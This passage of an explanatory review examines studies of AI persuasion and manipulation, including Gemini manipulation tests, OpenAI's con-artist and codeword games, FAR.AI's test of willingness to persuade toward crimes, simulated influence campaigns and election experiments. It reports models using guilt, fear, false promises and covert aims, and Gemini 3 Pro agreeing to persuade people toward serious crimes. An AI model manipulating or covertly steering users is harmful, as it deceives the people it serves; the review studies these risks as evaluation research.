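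The April version still labels the manipulation level "exploratory". It also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, which covers weapons and misaligned models but not manipulation. The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

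"Substantially" and "severe scale" are hard to measure in a test. In practice, the company relies on an "alert threshold", set below the critical level to give early warning, but the framework doesn't specify a number for it.

### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of one model against this level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Both groups gave their opinion before and after, and could donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

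The flashcards are the "non-AI baseline". They suit a threshold based on harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, but they are a weak comparison, because a human con artist, who also works without AI, would presumably be harder to beat.

Google DeepMind reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome among the chatbot's users with the odds among the flashcard readers. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

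Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the alert threshold. In a separate count, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

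In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) object that the test was too small to provide such evidence. By their reading of the company's chart, the odds of changing sides were on average more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars covered almost the whole chart.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If 15 of 50 people change sides after talking to the old model and 23 of 50 after talking to the new one, the odds ratio is

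(23 / 27) / (15 / 35) = 1.99,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.5. The new model may be far more manipulative or no more manipulative at all. Kowal and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro really was more effective. The doubling could also be luck, but the burden of proof in a safety test should fall on the claim that nothing got worse, and this test could not have supported that claim.

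### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues, whose team is mostly from Google DeepMind, followed up with nine larger studies of Gemini 3 Pro. They covered three subjects in each of three countries: the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants faced one of these tasks:

- **Public policy:** they considered a proposal, and could then sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus to support a civic group.
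- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a $1 bonus on their plan or ask to see a financial adviser.
- **Health:** they chose between two food supplements, one faster or stronger but with more drawbacks. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial pack or ask to see a health adviser.

(These are the American amounts.) The researchers had invented the civic groups, the funds and the supplements, and told participants so at the end.

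About a third of the participants read flashcards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was instructed not to deceive. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. Participants who started on the opposite side from the model "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale, so Ruth's move from 40 to 52 would count as a flip. Those who started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, and the last column compares the manipulative model with the flashcards.

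| Outcome | Flashcards | Hidden goal only | Manipulative instructions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
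| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

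Judged by its odds ratios against the flashcards, the manipulative model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also describes it as least effective in health. But much of this ranking is due to differences in how well the flashcards worked. The share of eligible participants whose beliefs the model strengthened was lowest in finance (49%), higher in policy (56%) and highest in health (59%). The flashcards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% in finance but 58% in health, where the researchers had presented them as reviews from focus groups. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may have made the health cards more convincing.

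Participants found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the other two. When given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it duller to talk to.

The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on belief, and the petition result is hard to interpret. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and their signature counted only if it also matched the model's goal. Someone who signs every petition would therefore count as a success only if the model had changed her mind. The rise from 34% to 40% could come entirely from changed opinions, without anyone becoming more willing to act on them.

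The studies also did not measure harm. The model steered some people towards the risky fund and others towards the steady one, and the researchers counted both as successes. They kept the stakes low because it would be unethical to talk participants out of their savings.

Outcomes differed between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. However, these comparisons pooled the chatbot and flashcard groups, so they show that participants in different countries changed their beliefs or took action at different rates, but not that the model's advantage over the flashcards differed. The policies and funds were also partly different in each country.

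### Do manipulative tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues separate efficacy, how far a model's attempts change people, from propensity, how often it uses manipulative tactics. To measure propensity, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning another group;
- sowing doubt about other sources of information;
- making people doubt their own perception;
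- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had manipulative instructions and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the version with manipulative instructions was hardly more persuasive. It flipped 49% of its opponents, compared with 46% for the other version, and none of the differences between the two on policy was statistically significant.

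In the other subjects, the manipulative instructions sometimes did make the model more persuasive. In finance they increased the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%, and in health they increased the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics explain these gains. The comparison version was also instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation, which may have made it less persuasive.

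Results varied by tactic. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those that maligned a group or sowed doubt about other sources were more likely to change beliefs. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The cause could also run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

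The counts are uncertain because people disagree about what qualifies as manipulation. The judge model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of those, experts agreed with the judge only a little more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed with lay raters no more than chance. The same judge scored both versions of the model, so the large gap between them is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

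Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model has reached the critical level. This is consistent with a framework about severe outcomes, but it means a model could use steadily more manipulative methods without moving closer to the threshold.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and places the model below the alert threshold. If 30% of flashcard readers changed their beliefs, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that 61% of the chatbot's users did. That sounds substantial, but the threshold is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge how much higher the ratio would have to be to reach it.

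The largest of several ratios is also an unstable summary. In the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, the highest ratio was 2.10 for policy and 4.76 for finance, so the maximum depends on which subjects the evaluators include. In a small sample, the largest ratio also tends to be one that chance has inflated.

By August the company no longer gave that figure on the card itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states that the model has some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations but remains below the alert threshold. It also cautions that the tests may not reveal everything the model can do and that, without safeguards, people could misuse it on a large scale. All of these tests used text, but King writes that the company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, which can take actions by themselves.

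### Games between models

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers can try. OpenAI avoids these problems in its two games by using a language model as the victim.

In MakeMeSay, the model under test gets a secret codeword, such as "caterpillar", and has to get GPT-4o to say it in conversation. OpenAI doesn't tell GPT-4o that it is in a game. The model under test loses if it says the word first or if GPT-4o guesses the codeword. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist who asks for donations, and GPT-4o plays the target. OpenAI tells GPT-4o that it has received $100 and can do what it likes with the money. OpenAI counts how often the con artist gets paid and what share of the money it takes.

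The o1 models did better than GPT-4o in these games, by as much as 20 percentage points in MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 later got paid more often than OpenAI's other models by asking for just two or three dollars out of the hundred, though it didn't collect the most money in total. These results are dated, since OpenAI has released much stronger models.

The games are useful for comparing versions of a model because a company can run them thousands of times overnight under identical conditions. They can also reveal tactics that nobody asked for, such as GPT-4.5's requests for small donations, a tactic familiar to human fundraisers. The codeword game also tests covert influence, which policy debates don't, because it only works if the other side fails to notice the aim.

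But a win shows only that the model under test got GPT-4o to pay. GPT-4o had no use for its $100, and OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable and helpful. A person who receives a suspicious request for money might hang up, ask a relative or check their bank balance. A score can also rise because OpenAI has updated GPT-4o, or fall because the model under test has learned to refuse to play a con artist. A low score caused by refusals reflects the model's willingness and is little evidence of its ability.

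There are other reasons to doubt tests that use simulated victims. In a 2024 test, Anthropic found that models were poor substitutes for human judges of persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with language models as participants. The model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated participants, more than twice its rate with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. Using simulated participants may well also change how often the manipulation succeeds.

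### Will the model try?

A scammer or a terrorist recruiter needs a model that is willing to help. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures this willingness with its Attempt-to-Persuade test, first released in August 2025. Evaluators instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement and check whether it tries. The statements range from the harmless, such as that cake is better than pie, through conspiracy theories, to incitement to terrorism and other serious crimes. The test doesn't measure whether the model succeeds, because researchers cannot ethically try to recruit real people to terrorism.

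FAR.AI built a separate test because ordinary refusal tests had missed models' willingness to persuade people to do harmful things. According to Kowal and colleagues, leading models refuse nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. In the August 2025 results, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

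Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never tried to persuade in the clearly harmful cases. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control over AI, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all the harmful requests, including ones about mass murder and human trafficking, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

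The wording of the prompt made some difference. The original instructions described the task as research and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. The reasoning setting mattered more, as Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of harmful cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The finding that it complies with almost anything therefore holds only for the brief setting. The setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude.

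The results for Gemini seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's own report, in which outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful responses. Both findings can be true if the testers mostly asked for harmful material directly, since models had already learned to refuse such requests. The report doesn't describe the prompts in enough detail to show whether they did. King notes that the company tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety separately from its manipulation studies.

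Willingness can change from one release to the next. Kowal and colleagues found that it rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro with no overall trend, and that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was more cautious than Gemini 3 Pro. But the GPT and Claude results show that developers can bring willingness close to zero. This is far easier than making a model less persuasive, because the skills used in persuasion are also useful for teaching, customer service and essay writing.

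### Simulated influence campaigns

Unlike the tests above, a test in Anthropic's 2026 system cards resembles an influence operation, in which a government or political group secretly spreads material through accounts made to look like those of ordinary people. Claude works on a simulated campaign to sway public opinion, and Anthropic looks at the help it gives with the operation rather than the effect of one conversation.

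Developers can run a campaign test with the model's normal safeguards in place to see whether it refuses, or with them removed to see how much of the work it could do for someone who had bypassed them. The second version matters because an organiser who no longer needs a large staff to write posts and run fake accounts may not care whether each post is more persuasive than a human's.

A simulated campaign is closer than a single conversation to the danger OpenAI described in 2025, when it argued that distribution and repeated exposure matter as much as persuasive writing. But the simulation has no real audience, so a model could complete every task and still produce a campaign that nobody would read. The test therefore measures the cost and labour of producing a campaign, but not its effect on public opinion.

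### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

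That condition excludes most of the cases recorded in the tests. A chatbot that frightens someone into giving 60 pence to a civic group has manipulated that person, by the definition that Akbulut and colleagues use, but has not caused significant harm. They give three reasons for counting such cases: experimenters cannot ethically cause serious harm, small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society, and before release a developer can observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its consequences.

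The second instrument is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, it lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This can involve persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception, so a campaign could fall under the Code even if it deceived nobody.

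By signing the Code, OpenAI committed to assessing harmful manipulation, even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework. Other developers' documents also cover the subject; xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity. The Code calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't prescribe a particular manipulation test or a pass mark, so each company chooses its own.

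## What do the results imply for elections and public debate?

Most of the experiments so far asked people about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues asked voters about candidates during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections.

### Conversations about candidates

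In the American experiment, 2,306 people first stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The model had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release. The conversations lasted only three rounds of messages.

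The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026) notes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effects were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, with voters who had opposed the model's candidate moving by about 10 points.

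A likely reason for the gap is that Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years and had little left to learn. Lin and colleagues also tested conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters can have had firm views. The effects there reached double digits, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, chatbots have more scope to persuade voters in referendums, local races and contests between little-known candidates than in an American presidential election.

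David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the United States, but added that intentions are not votes (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). If these are before-and-after counts, they include people who would have switched anyway. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the chatbots also lowered intended turnout among people who had favoured the other candidate. Keeping an opposing voter at home changes the margin by one vote, half the effect of getting that voter to switch.

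Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and the models became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stay factual. An AI system checked the claims, but politically balanced groups of laypeople reached the same conclusion. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this difference to the frequent finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the cause is an imbalance in what the models have learned. Accuracy scores also miss omissions, and Rand points out that a model can mislead people with true claims by leaving others out.

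### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from older experiments with different participants. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and a campaign-style video in the same experiment, and then compared newer models with one another. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, involved 19,145 American participants and seven models. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

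The only direct comparison is on immigration, where the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, but a fault in the survey replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points, using a figure from their own earlier study adjusted for differences between the samples.

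The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), had found no consistent difference between chatbots and videos. The later paper attributes the chatbots' new lead to better models, which is plausible, but the length of their replies and their prompts changed too. The old chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, and the new ones wrote more than 600. The old prompts drew on research on doorstep canvassing and told the model to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a similar strategy was the least persuasive of those tested. Some of the new lead may therefore come from longer replies and better instructions.

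Half of the chatbots in each experiment had only an instruction to persuade. The others had the information prompt that had worked best in Britain.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
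| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Chen and colleagues rank the models by their average over both prompts, which puts Claude first and Grok last in November, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. But a campaign would pick the best prompt for its model, and with their best prompts GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were level. The information prompt clearly hurt the GPT models in both experiments. The evidence that it helped Claude and Grok is much weaker, since their gains in August were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

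The prompt may have failed to help overall because newer models already supply plenty of facts without special instructions. To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Named sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 with the plain prompt used them most. The researchers warn against interpreting these links as causal, since a chatbot may well suggest a petition only after someone has changed their mind. They also question the test by Lin and colleagues, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally.

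In November every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and every model did better when it argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 26.2 points in that direction and 11.8 in the other. The American candidate experiment had the same pattern. But the audiences differed. The people who heard the liberal case had started out against it and may have been easier to persuade, so neither result shows that models argue better for the left.

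### What does a persuaded voter cost?

The 2025 study also estimated that chatbots could persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for advertising, but this estimate depends almost entirely on one assumption.

In the experiment behind the estimate, both a chatbot and a three-minute video raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 points at once and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers used the lasting 5 points. They then asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would survive if people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement that they could not skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers chose 1%, which leaves 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand views, or five cents a view, the cost per persuaded person is

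$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to. An advertisement on Meta's platforms produced conversations at $3.68 each, a version that offered a $1 reward brought this down to $2.64, and a conversation on the survey site Prolific cost about $2.39. Here they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive, so the cheapest figure is

$2.39 / 0.05 = $48.

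The estimate thus compares chatbots at full strength with advertisements at a hundredth of theirs. Other assumptions give very different prices.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 |

If both lose the same share of their effect, however large, the advertisement is about 48 times cheaper. Even a chatbot that loses nothing is cheaper only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2% of its effect. The chatbot probably loses a smaller share, since somebody who types replies is paying attention and somebody waiting for a video may not be, but how much smaller is unknown. The researchers concede that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with it more than people who arrived through Meta. The newer models' lead over the video,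 a factor of about one and a half, is too small to close the cost gap.

"Persuaded voter" is also a generous name for someone who came to support cheaper tuition for immigrants. The study didn't measure votes.

### A large effect on few people

The number of people whom a campaign persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States. If a campaign got every one of them to talk to a chatbot, and the 5-point effect held, it would persuade

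110,000 × 0.05 = 5,500 people.

By YouTube's estimate, a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers. At 0.05 points each, that comes to

42,000,000 × 0.0005 = 21,000 people.

The advertisement has a hundredth of the chatbot's effect on each person and persuades nearly four times as many.

The Meta experiment suggests that it would be hard to reach more people with the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation, only 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. Under the researchers' assumptions, about 57,000 people would change their minds if half of American adults saw the same advertisement. The researchers suspect that even this estimate is too high, because the advertisement came from a university and people respond more readily to universities than to most other senders.

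This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics' view that attention is scarcer than persuasive skill. Rand, whose experiments found some of the largest effects, also says it is hard to get people to engage. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people are suspicious of political messages in general and find reasons to discount politicians and newspapers they dislike. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however much AI produces.

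Rivals can use chatbots too. Suppose that equal numbers of likely Trump voters and likely Harris voters each talked to the other side's chatbot. From the effects that Lin and colleagues measured, the average shift would be

(3.9 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.2 points towards Harris,

less than a third of what the pro-Harris chatbot achieved by itself with Trump voters. The two sides don't cancel out completely, and they would cancel less if only one of them had access to the best models.

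The effects also fade. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, and in the contest with expert persuaders most of the effect had gone by the follow-up. Fading matters less for elections than for public opinion, because a campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day and can hold its conversations in the final week.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), Lisa Argyle's commentary in *Science*, calls AI effectively but not extraordinarily persuasive. That assessment seems about right for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

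### Chatbots that already have an audience

The companies that make popular chatbots don't have this problem. Six of the best-known services had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to a figure quoted by Chen and colleagues. If a slanted set of models moved those users by just 0.05 points, the same as the YouTube advertisement in the example, that would be about 60,000 people. The companies wouldn't have to buy advertising or invite anyone to a political discussion. The users are spread over many countries, and the 0.05-point effect is hypothetical, but repeated use could make the real effect larger.

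Vargiu and Nai therefore ask who controls the capacity to persuade, and want regulators to examine how companies train their models as well as what the models answer. Chen and colleagues (2026) also worry that, as people come to rely on AI agents for election information, an outsider who gained control of those agents could quickly run a campaign aimed at chosen groups.

A government can also influence a chatbot without owning or instructing it, through the text the chatbot is trained on. Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* describes *State media control influences large language models*, a study by American social scientists. The study found that collections of training text contained more than ten times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia. Models, including American ones such as Claude and ChatGPT, repeated phrases from that propaganda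 and gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, particularly in Chinese. The study did not measure how far such answers change readers' opinions.

For groups with little money, AI mainly lowers the cost of producing material. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will matter most through this change and through how states control its development. Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns test how much of the production work a model can do.

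Simon worries instead that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could further reduce already low trust, and that people may come to believe AI has rigged elections even where it has barely played a part. On this view, exaggerated claims about AI persuasion also do some damage.

### Do models persuade without instructions?

In nearly all the experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do when a user just wants information or advice. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and had five models discuss them with simulated users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked all the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques.

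It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies (99.96%), compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

This finding is less alarming than it sounds because ordinary explanation and encouragement count as persuasion techniques. The most common technique was the "logical appeal", which can be as simple as explaining why a sales plan might fail. It appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. More than half of the replies about mental health contained encouragement. Long replies also have more room for techniques than short comments. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. The users were also simulated, so there were no real opinions to change.

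Their comparison of the same models with and without instructions to persuade is more informative. When instructed to persuade, the models used more logical appeals (77.4%) and much more framing (presenting a matter from a chosen angle). Prompts for users to reflect fell by 17.6 points and almost disappeared. Without those instructions, then, the models behave differently and leave users more room to think for themselves. Researchers would have to question real users before and after ordinary conversations to find out whether these still shift opinions.

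### Is anyone using it?

Public evidence of real political use is much thinner than the experimental evidence. Tadepalli infers from this that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over to the world. He argues that if it did, we should see it working, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now get very persuasive models, but we don't see that.

People have used AI covertly to try to persuade others. OpenAI has caught influence operations on its own platform, and the Zurich researchers' accounts posted well over a thousand comments on Reddit before anyone told the forum's members. Neither case shows that AI changed opinion on a large scale.

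But a modest effect would be hard to see. According to the estimate Vargiu and Nai give, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and nobody could separate a shift that small from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather on an election result. Tadepalli's argument is therefore much stronger against claims that AI has become irresistible than against claims that it is somewhat more persuasive than an advertisement. A field experiment could settle more. A campaign would invite a random half of its target voters to talk to a chatbot and later survey both halves. The survey would need to include the many people who ignored the invitation, because paid online studies don't capture their indifference.

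### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasive chatbots can also be useful. In the experiments Simon lists, they reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about the HPV vaccine and increased support for action on climate change. A chatbot has a clear advantage over a leaflet in countering conspiracy theories, because people often believe the same theory for different reasons and a chatbot can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

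Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), cited by Poungpeth and colleagues, found that language models can also effectively convince people to *believe* conspiracies. The benefit therefore depends on who runs the chatbot and how accurate it is. Fact-heavy prompts tend to produce more errors, which is a particular problem for a service meant to correct them.

Debunkers, like campaigns, struggle to get people's attention. Someone who is sure that the moon landings were faked has little reason to open a conversation with a chatbot that disagrees, and may trust it less than a friend who shares the belief. Simon argues that the bottlenecks limit AI persuasion in general, whether it is used for good or ill. A health service that already talks to worried parents would have a much easier start than a website that has to attract them.

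### Do labels help?

Many proposals for regulating AI persuasion would require labels that tell people when a machine wrote a message. The experiments suggest that these labels do little to make messages less persuasive. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 on a five-point scale, compared with an effect of 0.36 for the conversation as a whole. The margin of error was about 0.06 either way, so a label could have changed the effect by at most about a fifth. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, reached the same conclusion for written messages. People in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs and in Tomaino's experiments were also no harder to persuade when they thought their partner was an AI.

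However, all these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers showed them the message. Outside a study, a label might make someone close the window before the argument starts, an effect that none of these experiments measured.

People may also want to know whom they are talking to even if the answer doesn't change their opinion, and that alone justifies labels. But covert operators won't label their chatbots, and a label on an honest chatbot doesn't show whether its maker has trained it to favour a party. Besides labels, Vargiu and Nai therefore want companies to publish the aims of their post-training, and they expect that campaign law will have to limit political outreach by AI.
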